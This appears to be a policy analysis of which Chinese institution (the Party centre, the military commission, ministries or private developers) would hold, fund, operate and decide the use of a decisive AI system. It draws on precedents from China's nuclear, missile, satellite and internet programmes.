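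In practice this often means an innovation consortium. Cheung reports that China has set up about two dozen at the central level. Central agencies choose the members, a state-owned company leads, and universities and private companies join. The consortia he names work on products such as carbon fibre, electronic components and low-flying aircraft. Others work on computing networks, but none appears to be building a frontier model.

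A consortium could give the leadership a ready-made way to merge private AI laboratories. A state-owned company usually leads such a consortium, but China's best models come mostly from private companies, so the leader would know less about the work than its junior partners. Officials could put a private developer in charge instead, but the Party would then depend heavily on that developer.

### Johnson's argument about AGI

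A leader who already wanted a decisive AI system would be more likely to prepare for one. In a Jamestown Foundation article, Matthew Johnson places AGI among the Party's top priorities. He traces this aim to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included general-purpose models among its research goals.

Two Politburo study sessions are central to Johnson's argument. At the first, in October 2018, Xi called AI a strategic lever in international competition and urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones". At the second, in April 2025, he asked for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software that China could control itself. DeepSeek had released its R1 model three months earlier, and Johnson thinks R1's success persuaded the leadership that AGI was attainable. Between the sessions, the city of Beijing adopted measures to support research on general AI, and Shanghai published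 a list of AGI subfields in the same month as the second session.

Most of China's AI policy concerns ordinary uses in factories, hospitals and offices, which seems to count against Johnson's thesis. He replies that widespread use and frontier research support each other. Widespread use brings in money and political support, and frontier research gives the state a capability that foreigners can't withhold. This is coherent, but it makes his thesis hard to disprove, because almost any AI policy would count as support for one aim or the other. He also concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. The ambiguity of the Chinese term weakens some of the later evidence too.

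Even if Johnson is right about the Party's ambitions, there is little in his evidence about who would hold the models. In his account, Xi sets the direction, and city governments, MIIT, the State Council, research institutes and companies such as Alibaba carry it out. Johnson expects success to bind AGI models to the Party-state and influence how companies align, deploy and export them. The Party could do all of that through regulations and appointments while the weights stayed on a company's computers.

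### How *AI 2027* imagines a merger

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes what full commitment from China's leadership might look like. In the scenario, the general secretary realises in mid-2026 that China is falling behind and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first have to share information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company, and share their data, computers and methods.

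The collective gets a guarded development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station on China's east coast, with a huge data centre and secure housing for the researchers. It soon has the use of almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. Early in 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American model, which helps the collective catch up.

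In AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, the general secretary and the Party leadership hold political control while a company leads the research. This is close to the Party-centre view, but the scenario only illustrates that view and doesn't test it. It mostly treats the Chinese leadership as a single actor, so rivalry between ministries and generals hardly affects the plot.

China has not followed the scenario's timetable. In September 2026 Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi still had competing models, and there was no public sign of a forced merger. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu all use computers in Ulanqab, but as separate customers. The leadership might still order a merger if it believed a decisive system was near. It would then have to build the secure site, move the staff and get rival teams to cooperate, and the scenario allows about a year for this.

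### Which powers a leader could exercise alone

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a model that can disable foreign command networks. Xi learns of it and puts it under a five-person group led by Cai Qi in the Party's General Office. Neither the State Council nor the PLA has any authority over the group. Even then, Xi would have much more control over some of the five powers involved in holding a system than over others.

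Xi could exercise the licensing power almost alone. He could stop a model's release with a single instruction, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would enforce. He would first need to know that the model existed, but once he did, no Chinese regulator could overrule him.

The five officials could order funding nearly as easily, but they would find it much harder to judge how much was needed. The finance ministry would pay and the NDRC would find the electricity. If the company's engineers said they needed another 100,000 processors, the officials would have little basis for refusing. The engineers would have reasons to exaggerate, and the only other people able to check their figures would probably work for a competitor or the military.

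Possession would be even harder. Xi could order the company to move the weights to a protected site. He might have them guarded by the Central Guard Bureau, which protects senior leaders and works under the General Office, although its members are soldiers. But the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a single portable drive, so anyone who had worked with them before the move might have kept a copy. Xi could not rule that out by ordering the move or guarding the new site.

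Xi could not operate the system without engineers. The General Office is good at managing documents and enforcing discipline, but that does not prepare it to run a data centre. Even MOST, probably the largest office of any Party commission, had only 364 authorised posts before the 2023 reforms, or more than 1,000 people including Cheung's count of its affiliated bodies. Most of these staff manage research programmes. The group would have to keep the company's staff or borrow specialists from the PLA, and those people would know about the system's faults before Xi did.

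That leaves the power to decide how the system is used, which is the most important power in this argument. Xi could reserve it for himself on the strength of his rank. He could also protect it by having the weights encrypted and the key split between two offices, so that nobody could start the system without both. Encryption would help most while the system was off. Once it was running, its administrators might be able to copy the weights or give the system other tasks, unless the hardware prevented this.

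How far Xi could control the system would also depend on what it did. He could personally approve a single attack on an enemy's networks, but a system used for research might carry out thousands of tasks a day, and he could set only its general aims. The people running it would have to decide which experiments served those aims and which results he needed to see. Xi raised a similar problem in a July 2026 speech, asking how security can be ensured when algorithms take part in decisions, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

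### Truthful reports and rival organs

All five powers depend on information, and Xi would get most of it from people whose careers depended on the system. The Asia Society considers which officials can make frontier AI "legible to Xi" a key question. Expert briefings help only up to a point, because an outside academic can explain how a technology works but can't tell the Politburo whether a particular laboratory is hiding a failed test. The speaker at the Politburo's 2025 session, for example, was Zheng Nanning, an engineering professor known for his work on self-driving vehicles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

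Defenders of the Party-centre view can reasonably reply that Xi does not have to rely on one source. The CAC and MOST report through Cai and Ding, and state security has its own officers. The military has a separate channel through the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which since 2018 has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen to find commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. The Asia Society thinks these groups give the PLA a direct way to pass its own assessments of frontier AI to the top. If these channels disagreed about a model, Xi would know that someone was mistaken or lying.

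He could extend the same method to the system itself. Company engineers might run it while officers guarded the building and state security inspected the logs, so that no organ could misuse it without another noticing. Xi could also punish anyone who deceived him. Trivium China, a policy consultancy, reported that his defence ministry announced an investigation in January 2026 of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, then the two most senior generals. But every additional inspector would also know the secret and might copy the weights. Fear of punishment also gives subordinates a reason to hide bad news, which could make their reports less reliable.

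Xi's age is another difficulty. He is 73, and Thomas thinks Xi delegates partly to save energy as he ages. If Xi became seriously ill, the computers would keep running while the Party worked out who controlled them. An organ such as the CMC has rules and deputies for such a period, although some analysts think the CMC has become largely ceremonial. A small group whose authority came only from its closeness to Xi would lose that authority once he could no longer govern. Whoever had the keys and the engineers at that moment would have great influence over the succession.

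A leader who saw these problems would want the system's operator to be competent but politically weak. The CMC and the large ministries have their own hierarchies and interests, whereas a company has no troops and the state can take its founder's passport overnight. Xi's safest choice might therefore be to leave the system at the company where its engineers already work, station guards and a Party official there, and reserve the decisions for himself.

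## The case that no organ is in charge and companies hold the models

If a Chinese developer finished training a decisive system tomorrow, the weights would be on computers the company owned or rented, and its own engineers would be running the system. No official would have to decide this. For the system to end up anywhere else, a state organ would have to notice it, judge it correctly and order a transfer.

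On the fourth view, no organ is clearly in charge of China's most powerful AI system, so the companies would keep it, at least at first. This describes China in late 2026 well but is less convincing as a forecast, because China's leaders could put one organ in charge as soon as they thought it necessary.

### The expertise-authority gap

The best account of this scattered responsibility is the Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis of the officials who might take part in AI talks with the United States. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the organisations able to test advanced models have little power over developers, while those with power lack the skill to test the models. The Asia Society sees the same problem in Washington, where the government's main testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release.

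Much of China's expertise in frontier AI risk is in research institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened earlier that year under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither institute is a regulator, and the bodies with authority specialise in other areas. The CAC's expertise is mainly in content, the Ministry of Public Security polices companies' network security, and the NDRC concentrates on data centres and industrial policy. The Asia Society judges that none of them is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risk.

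China had a chance to create an AI safety institute in 2024. The Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, and Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told China it would need one to be considered for an invitation. After months of debate, officials settled instead on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, MIIT's research academy CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua University. The association does not test models, though several of its members do. Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association has any power that its members didn't already have.

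The United States can also test models in secret, which Chinese institutes appear unable to do. Since April 2024 its nuclear security agency has examined Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether they could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. The Asia Society found no equivalent link between China's technical institutes and its security agencies, and Chinese testers do not seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI does. Officials cannot openly test whether a model can break into military networks, so without secret testing they would have to rely largely on the developer's own results, which the developer might have reasons to play down.

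However, outsiders would struggle to detect secret testing in China, and the Ministry of State Security already takes part in some cyber evaluations. A government can also act before it has settled who should evaluate models. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that foreign adversaries could bypass its safeguards. Chinese officials could also act against a model based on a rough judgement of what it could do.

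### Who has represented China in AI talks

Delegations to talks with the United States partly show which bodies represent China on AI. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led a Chinese delegation from five ministries and agencies and one Party commission, none of them military. The talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalists ran the talks and the institutions behind them lacked both technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

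In 2026 economic officials took over China's AI talks with the United States. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a new government dialogue, and on 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese team to meet the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York. They had come to discuss trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last line. The commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

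The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would be held on 27 November. It too placed the preparations under the trade mechanism. Gilad Abiri described the round as forthcoming in a Caixin commentary published three days before that date. It is unclear whether the round took place or who attended. These accounts of the September meeting name only one Chinese participant, He Lifeng, although Sheehan heard that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, had helped arrange the dialogue.

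Beijing's choice of He Lifeng does not show that he would control a decisive system. He leads China's trade negotiations, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. Once Washington had given the subject to the Treasury, He Lifeng was the natural person for Beijing to send. The Asia Society also warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most.

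The absence of soldiers is also weak evidence. As far as Sheehan knows, the American side in 2024 came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department, but that does not show that the Pentagon had no claim to a decisive American system.

The Chinese and US armed forces also hold their own meetings. In November 2026 they met in Washington to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*.

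The two presidents dealt with military AI themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, after they met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. If only Xi can settle such questions, He's team would include no generals regardless of which organ was going to hold a decisive system.

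China's choice of officials to staff the new incident channel could provide better evidence. An official who received an American warning about a Chinese model would need to find out what the model was doing and get the company to stop it, so the choice would show whom China's leaders trusted with both tasks. But in mid-November public statements still did not say who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

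The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. To do this, China would have to send people who know how to test models, which might push it to choose among its institutes. The Asia Society thinks the dialogue could lead China to concentrate testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them more authority.

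### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chinese leaders who expected a decisive AI system soon would have a strong reason to choose an organ to hold it. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, staged a debate on whether the leaders expected such a system. The debate is between two invented characters, a "Believer", who argues that China is racing the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it.

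The Believer points out that the Politburo called for developing AGI in spring 2023, and that Premier Li Qiang and Xi both met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, after his company's success in early 2025. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry over five years.

The Skeptic answers that the money was for the whole industry, including robotics and new materials. A few months after the Politburo meeting, an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* explained that the term meant AI that could do many kinds of task, and that such AI was still at an early stage. An earlier state "megaproject" in AI had spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. When MIIT invited proposals on AGI, it listed AGI beside the metaverse and asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips. The Skeptic also claims that nobody in China was building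 clusters of 100,000 chips, because the country's chips were spread over many small sites.

ChinaTalk thought the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy, and found no central AGI project. It warned that this assessment applied only to the time of writing. It said a radical concentration of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could indicate that China had begun to race toward AGI.

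The Skeptic's point about clusters looks out of date, since Epoch AI estimates that one commercial campus in Ulanqab now exceeds that scale. But in late 2026 there was still no public sign of a central AGI project. When officials let in some of Nvidia's H200 chips, they divided them among several competing companies. A government trying to assemble a single project would be unlikely to do that.

The tone of public statements has changed somewhat. In July 2026, Xi gave a speech on keeping AI under human control. The Believer had argued that anyone who worries about AI threatening humanity also believes in very powerful AI. By that reasoning, the speech suggests that Xi takes such systems more seriously than the Skeptic assumed. It is not evidence that he wants to build one first, since a leader who feared losing control of AI might prefer to go slowly.

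Several company founders are much more ambitious than the officials. Liang has said that DeepSeek's "destination is AGI", and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Founders benefit from talking this way to recruits and investors. But if one of them succeeded, a company would have a decisive system before the state had chosen who should receive it.

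### The state as investor, regulator and customer

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) concluded from company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents that the state's approach to private AI firms is more collaborative than the usual picture of command from above. This matters because the companies' independence would mean little if the state already ran them from the inside.

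As an investor, the state typically holds a minority stake. Board seats and preferred shares give it some influence over strategy, but private managers, often the founders, run the business day to day. As a regulator, the central government sets goals and local governments pursue them with subsidies and selective oversight, while companies help shape the rules. As a customer, the state tightly limits what suppliers may do with government data, so firms often develop their products with public, synthetic or privately owned data.

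A board seat could still matter a great deal for a decisive system. A state-appointed director might learn about an unreleased model months before the CAC did, because companies discuss expensive training runs with their boards. This access varies between companies. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, according to ChinaTalk, whereas DeepSeek's only funding at the time came from its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer.

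Cheng and Lim do not claim to have found every channel of state influence, and their documents describe ordinary business. Their case studies include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu but not Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek. A company's constitution, which can show who appoints its directors, does not show what a founder would do after a telephone call from the Party's General Office. The study is therefore good evidence that managers control their companies' models in normal times, but much weaker evidence that they could refuse an order from the Party leadership.

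### What published weights change

Publishing a model's weights ends exclusive possession, but it affects each of the five powers differently. The table compares a published model with one that a company keeps for internal use.

| Power | Model kept for internal use | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| To license | No organ, under the CAC's filing rules | The CAC for public services in mainland China; no Chinese regulator for copies abroad |
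| To fund | Mostly the company and its investors | The same for training, but each user pays to run a copy |
| To possess | The company, often on rented computers | Anyone with a copy and enough chips |
| To operate | The company's engineers | Each user's staff |
| To decide use | The company's managers | Each user |

Rival governments could run the same published model, so it could be decisive only if one of them had a large advantage in something else, most likely computing power. If a company published a model that could do the work of a good AI researcher, a government with chips for a million copies would gain far more from it than one with chips for a thousand. Control of the data centres would then matter most, which is again an argument for the NDRC and the other civilian planners. At present the American lead in computing power would make such a release more useful to the United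 States than to China.

A company that published its model's weights would still keep some advantages, because the weights do not reveal the training data, the failed experiments or the methods its engineers worked out. A ministry or an army unit could run the published model, but it would still need those engineers to build the next one.

The state also has little time to intervene before a model is published, because a developer can put a finished model online after only a few weeks of testing. If the company underestimated the model's abilities and no official had tested it independently, China could give away a decisive system by mistake. The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October might let officials object beforehand, but only if they knew which models to worry about.

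Some large Chinese companies already do not publish the weights of their best models. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, in September 2025 without publishing the weights, and ByteDance offers its main Doubao models as an online service. Baidu, by contrast, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after its chief executive had long defended keeping its models closed. Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi were still publishing the weights of leading models in 2026.

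This split probably has more to do with business than with strategy. Alibaba and ByteDance can sell access to a closed model through their own cloud services and apps, while a smaller developer gains users and a reputation by giving its weights away. The split does not show that Chinese developers as a group have begun to hide dangerous models. Outsiders cannot rule out that one of them has, however, because they can see only the weights a company publishes, not every model it has trained. Even the most open company is also the only holder of its best model until it releases the weights.

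### How quickly scattered authority could end

This view is weakest in assuming that present arrangements would survive the discovery of a decisive system. Chinese officials have moved quickly against technology companies before. In November 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had criticised financial regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. Xi would have a much stronger reason to act against a company whose system could settle a contest between states, and he could assign the matter to a trusted subordinate without first reforming the bureaucracy.

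Stopping a company is easier than taking over its work, though. Regulators needed only a legal announcement to halt Ant's listing, but to take over a decisive model they would have to secure every copy of the weights, keep the engineers working and find someone able to check what the system was doing. The expertise-authority gap would make each of these tasks harder, and new legal powers would not close it.

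How long a company could keep control would depend mostly on when officials found out what its model could do. A model that broke into foreign networks might be detected within days. One that sped up its developer's research could stay hidden for longer, because to outsiders the company would just seem to be doing well. The company would still need more chips and electricity to exploit its lead, and asking for them would attract official attention. An ambitious founder might also tell the leadership early, hoping for money and protection, before an employee or the Ministry of State Security did.

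Once the leadership knew, the company would probably lose control over the system's use well before it lost the weights. It would still possess and operate the system, but it would no longer be true that nobody was in charge.

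## Who held earlier decisive technologies: bombs, missiles and satellites

China's leaders have decided before who should hold a technology that could change the balance between states, most clearly with the atomic bomb. If they had given every such technology to the CMC, military custody of a decisive AI system would look likely, even though the PLA has no known laboratory able to build one.

China's armed forces received the finished weapons, but most of the institutes and factories that made them stayed with government ministries and later became state-owned companies. Senior Party leaders set the aims of the weapons programmes and kept control over whether the weapons would be used. Semiconductors and the internet stayed mainly in civilian hands, although the PLA depends on both.

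### Who built the bomb

China's nuclear weapons programme officially began on 15 January 1955, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *China Builds the Bomb* (Lewis and Xue, 1988), the standard history in English, traces the decision to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. In July 1955 the leadership put Chen Yun and Bo Yibo, who managed the economy, and Nie Rongzhen, a marshal, in charge of atomic energy, according to *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025), a history of the programme.

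China's bomb program at first had a civilian cover. The 1956 national science plan ranked atomic energy first among its 12 research priorities but mentioned only peaceful uses. Chen says the plan implicitly included work on the bomb and that planners chose the public wording for practical reasons.

China created a ministry for the work in the same year and from 1958 called it the Second Ministry of Machine Building, a name that didn't reveal its purpose. The ministry was part of the government, not the PLA, although its first minister, Song Renqiong, was a general. It ran the uranium plants and a weapons design institute, and shared control of the country's main atomic research institute with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

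The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply China with a prototype bomb but withdrew the offer in June 1959. Its specialists left the unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou in August 1960. JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American government translation of the official Chinese history, reports that the ministry's inspectors then found 1,395 problems at the plant, and that factories and other organisations in 22 cities supplied more than 400,000 instruments and components. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium on 14 January 1964.

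The armed forces influenced the research through Nie. From 1958 he headed the National Defence Science and Technology Commission, which directed military research under the CMC. At a 1961 conference another marshal, He Long, wanted to concentrate on aircraft and other conventional weapons. Nie won the argument for nuclear weapons and missiles with the defence minister's support, according to Ray (2015) in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*. That year Nie's commission set up joint groups to coordinate the academy's scientists with the Second Ministry and the missile designers, but it did not take over the ministry's plants.

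### Zhou Enlai's special commission

In 1962 the Second Ministry proposed to test a bomb within two years. Mao Zedong approved, and in November the Party leadership set up a special commission of 15 people to make sure the test happened. Premier Zhou Enlai was chairman. The other members were seven vice premiers, including Nie and He Long, and seven officials of ministerial rank, including Liu Jie, who headed the Second Ministry, and General Zhang Aiping of the PLA's General Staff.

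The commission could move people, materials and money between organisations that normally had no authority over one another. It had no laboratories of its own, and Chen describes it as less substantial than a research institution. It was effective because its members ran the organisations that had the laboratories, factories and troops.

In April 1964, as it prepared for the first nuclear test, the commission created a command department under Zhang Aiping, who reported directly to Zhou, according to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from Taylor Fravel's book *Active Defense*. That September the commission debated whether to test in October or wait until spring. Zhou asked Mao and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, to decide. Mao preferred October, reasoning that the bomb would scare people anyway.

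Five days before China exploded the device on 16 October 1964, Zhou wrote to Mao and seven other leaders. In the *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al.* (1964), he proposed letting the team at the test site choose the exact day according to the weather. He asked for the General Staff to take charge of air defence, and made Liu Jie responsible for secrecy and for moving documents and equipment to safety.

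The Party leadership directed the programme and a government ministry built the device. Soldiers and ministry officials shared the job of protecting it. Mao, who chaired both the Party and the CMC, had the final say on when to test. But he acted on advice from Zhou's commission, and Zhou, as premier, supervised the preparations.

Zhou's commission is the best precedent for the view that Xi and the Party centre would hold a decisive AI system directly. But it supports that view only in part, because the commission never replaced the ministry's engineers or the PLA's guards.

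### From a test device to a missile force

Soon after the test, Zhou passed on the Party leadership's timetable for turning the device into a weapon. China was to drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, put a warhead on a missile in 1966 and test a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and it did all three on time.

The missiles began as a military project in 1956, when the Ministry of National Defence founded a research academy for them. In January 1965 the academy became the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, one of the government's industrial ministries. The leadership thus moved missile design and production out of the defence ministry shortly before the PLA formed a force to fire the missiles.

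That force, the Second Artillery, was founded in July 1966. One study claims that the force, inspired by the Red Guards, the radical youth movement of the Cultural Revolution, pushed for the dangerous test of a live nuclear missile that October. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* disputes this. Published Chinese histories show that the technical organisations presented their findings at a CMC meeting early in the year, and that on 11 March a meeting chaired by Zhou made the decision to test, before the Second Artillery existed.

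In 1967 the CMC issued regulations that put the new missile force's development, deployments, movements and operations under its direct control. The CMC commanded the army, navy and air force through regional headquarters, but missile units took their orders directly from Beijing, as Cunningham (2019) explains in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*. So the CMC firmly established its control of nuclear weapons about three years after China's first nuclear test, when there were units to operate them.

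The political turmoil of those years also increased the military's role in the industry. The special commission approved a reactor for nuclear submarines in August 1965, but two years later builders had done little more than the earthworks and masonry for the main building. The CMC then sent a special letter calling on everyone involved to cooperate and speed up the work. In July 1968 Mao told the PLA to help with the construction, and workers completed the reactor in April 1970. Zhou still sent his own teams to supervise the power test. If China's civilian agencies stopped functioning in a future crisis, an AI project might similarly come under the army's influence without anyone planning it.

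The special commission gave up much of its control once the bombs worked. Zhou passed the power to approve nuclear matters down to the Second Ministry, and gave parts of the field to Nie's commission and to another office that supervised the defence industry. The special commission then turned to long-range missiles and satellites. If Xi set up a similar group for AI, it might direct the programme closely only until the system worked reliably.

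### Who keeps the warheads

The Rocket Force, formerly the Second Artillery, has the missiles, but its launch units don't normally have the warheads. Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010) reports the analyst Mark Stokes's finding that the CMC keeps strict control of the warheads through a central storage system, which the missile force manages separately from its launch units. Cunningham places the main depot in tunnels under a mountain in Shaanxi province. The commander of a missile brigade therefore can't normally launch a nuclear attack with the weapons on his base.

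Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them away from their launchers. They think Xi's purge of the high command makes it unlikely that the military would receive warheads in normal times. This seems to conflict with Stokes's account, in which a branch of the military already holds the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues probably mean that the warheads would not go to the units that launch the missiles.

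Accounts also differ on who can order their use. Cunningham writes that the top leaders on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise it. The Washington Times (2024) says that the CMC has sole authority, but also reports a US Air Force research institute's conclusion that Xi has the final say. A 1996 Chinese military text allows the missile force to counterattack only on the CMC's order.

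These accounts are compatible if the Standing Committee would make the political decision and the CMC would send the order. Since Xi leads both bodies, the distinction may matter little while he is in office. In either case, the officers who guard the weapons and the crews who would fire them have no say in whether to use them.

China's leaders have accepted a military disadvantage to keep this control over nuclear weapons. Cunningham notes that China probably has technical locks on its warheads, so it could store them with its missiles without much risk of an unauthorised launch. It still stores them separately, even though this makes it harder for the force to survive a surprise attack and respond.

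#### A weapon that stayed in the laboratory

As far as outsiders can tell, the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, never reached China's missile force. Chinese scientists began work on it in 1977 and tested a finished design on 29 September 1988. Some of them had thought it unnecessary and feared it would delay more important work on making warheads smaller. They obeyed their orders but combined the two lines of research.

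Ray finds no evidence that China deployed the weapon. He suggests that the leadership wanted a "technology reserve", meaning it would master a rival's capability and decide later whether to use it. Under such an arrangement, the scientists keep the most important asset, the knowledge of how to make the weapon. Xi might likewise have an AI system's abilities demonstrated and then leave the system with its developers.

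### Satellites and astronauts

The armed forces have also led programmes with large civilian uses, such as human spaceflight. The Politburo Standing Committee approved China's programme in September 1992, and Yang Liwei became the first Chinese astronaut in space in October 2003. The agency in charge has long been part of the CMC's equipment department, and the astronauts belong to a PLA unit. Yet much of the research on China's space station concerns biology, materials and physics, and a civilian professor, Gui Haichao, joined a crew in 2023.

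The BeiDou navigation satellites are a better comparison with AI because ordinary people use them every day. China started the project in 1994 so that its forces would not depend on the American Global Positioning System (GPS). It launched the first satellites in 2000 and opened the completed worldwide service in 2020. The military has led the programme throughout. Phones, cars and fishing boats receive an open signal, while the armed forces have a more secure encrypted service.

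BeiDou shows that the military can hold a technology with many civilian uses, which weakens a common objection to military custody of AI. The CMC could hold an AI system and let companies use it, much as it lets them use the satellites. But a company using an AI model has to send its questions and documents to the computers that run it, while a phone can work out its position from BeiDou without sending anything back. Many firms would hesitate to send commercial secrets to the PLA, and foreign customers would probably refuse.

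In both programmes the military sets the requirements and directs the work, but civilians do most of the building. The main contractor for the rockets and spacecraft is the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned company descended from the Seventh Ministry.

### Technologies that stayed civilian

Companies own China's nuclear power industry, although it came out of the same laboratories as the bomb. During the push for the bomb, nuclear work for power stations, medicine and agriculture shrank or stopped. According to Chen, the industry turned back towards civilian energy in the 1970s. The Second Ministry became the Ministry of Nuclear Industry in 1982 and a state-owned corporation in 1988. China's first nuclear power station, at Qinshan near Shanghai, began supplying the grid in December 1991.

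The military can still benefit from the civilian nuclear industry. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the 1980s, and its stock was about 2.9 tonnes in 2023. The Pentagon expects it to use civilian facilities to make more. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that two fast reactors at Xiapu in Fujian province could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China insists that the reactors are for civilian use only, and some experts consider them an inefficient way to make bomb material. If the Pentagon is right, the armed forces will get the plutonium they need from civilian power stations without running them. They could use AI companies in a similar way.

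Semiconductors matter to almost every modern weapon, and missile designers were among their first Chinese customers in the 1960s. But civilian ministries, and later companies, built most of the industry. The PLA and state-owned arms firms have workshops for specialised chips, but the most advanced Chinese production lines belong to companies such as SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000. The state supports these companies mostly through civilian bodies such as the finance ministry.

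China's internet began in universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose network opened the country's first full connection in April 1994. The PLA needed better communications, and according to Cunningham its leaders proposed that year that the civilian government lead construction of a modern network, which civilians would use in peacetime and the armed forces in war. However, the missile force has a dedicated command network, separate from the public internet. The military was thus willing to share most of the infrastructure as long as it alone controlled the part that carries its orders.

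A similar division put AI research on the civilian side. In March 1986 four senior scientists persuaded Deng Xiaoping to start a national high-technology programme, named the 863 Programme after the date. Evan Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) shows how much it drew on people and methods from the nuclear and missile projects. But the leadership gave only space and lasers to the defence science commission. Computing and automation, which included early work on intelligent machines, went to the civilian State Science and Technology Commission, the predecessor of MOST. Nobody at the time expected AI to decide wars, so this division is better evidence of where the research started than of who would hold a decisive system.

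### The armed police and the coast guard

The CMC's takeover of the armed police and the coast guard in 2018 is weak evidence about who would control a new technology, because both are armed organisations. The armed police guard government buildings and put down riots, and the coast guard confronts foreign ships in disputed waters. Until 2018 the coast guard belonged to a civilian agency, the State Oceanic Administration, and local officials could call on the armed police.

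Like the firefighters and gold miners, the armed police's hydropower engineers, who built dams and repaired them after disasters, left the armed forces in the same reform. They became a state-owned construction company, China Anneng. By that precedent, an AI system that attacked networks on command might go to the CMC, while the company that trained it would stay outside the CMC.

### The cases compared by the five powers

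The table applies the five powers of holding to these technologies. "Licence" here means permission to go ahead with a programme or service, because no regulator licensed the bomb the way the CAC licenses chatbots.

| Technology | Licence | Funding | Possession | Operation | Decision on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, 1964 | Mao and senior Party leaders | Central government, directed by the special commission | Second Ministry until the test | Soldiers and ministry engineers at the test site | Mao and Liu Shaoqi, for the test |
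| Nuclear weapons today | Party leadership | Central government | Mainly the Rocket Force, with warheads in a central depot | Mainly the Rocket Force | Xi, through the CMC and perhaps the Politburo Standing Committee |
| Human spaceflight | Politburo Standing Committee | Central government | Military-led space agency | PLA and state-owned companies | Military-led space agency |
| BeiDou | Central leadership | Central government | Military-led programme | Military-led programme | The PLA for the secure service, each user for the open signal |
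| Nuclear power | State Council and the nuclear safety regulator | State-owned companies and banks | State-owned companies | The companies' engineers | Companies and grid planners |
| Semiconductors | Usually no special licence | Companies and public funds | Companies | Companies | Customers |
| Internet | MIIT and the CAC | Mostly telecommunications and internet companies | The same companies | The same companies | Users, within the CAC's rules |

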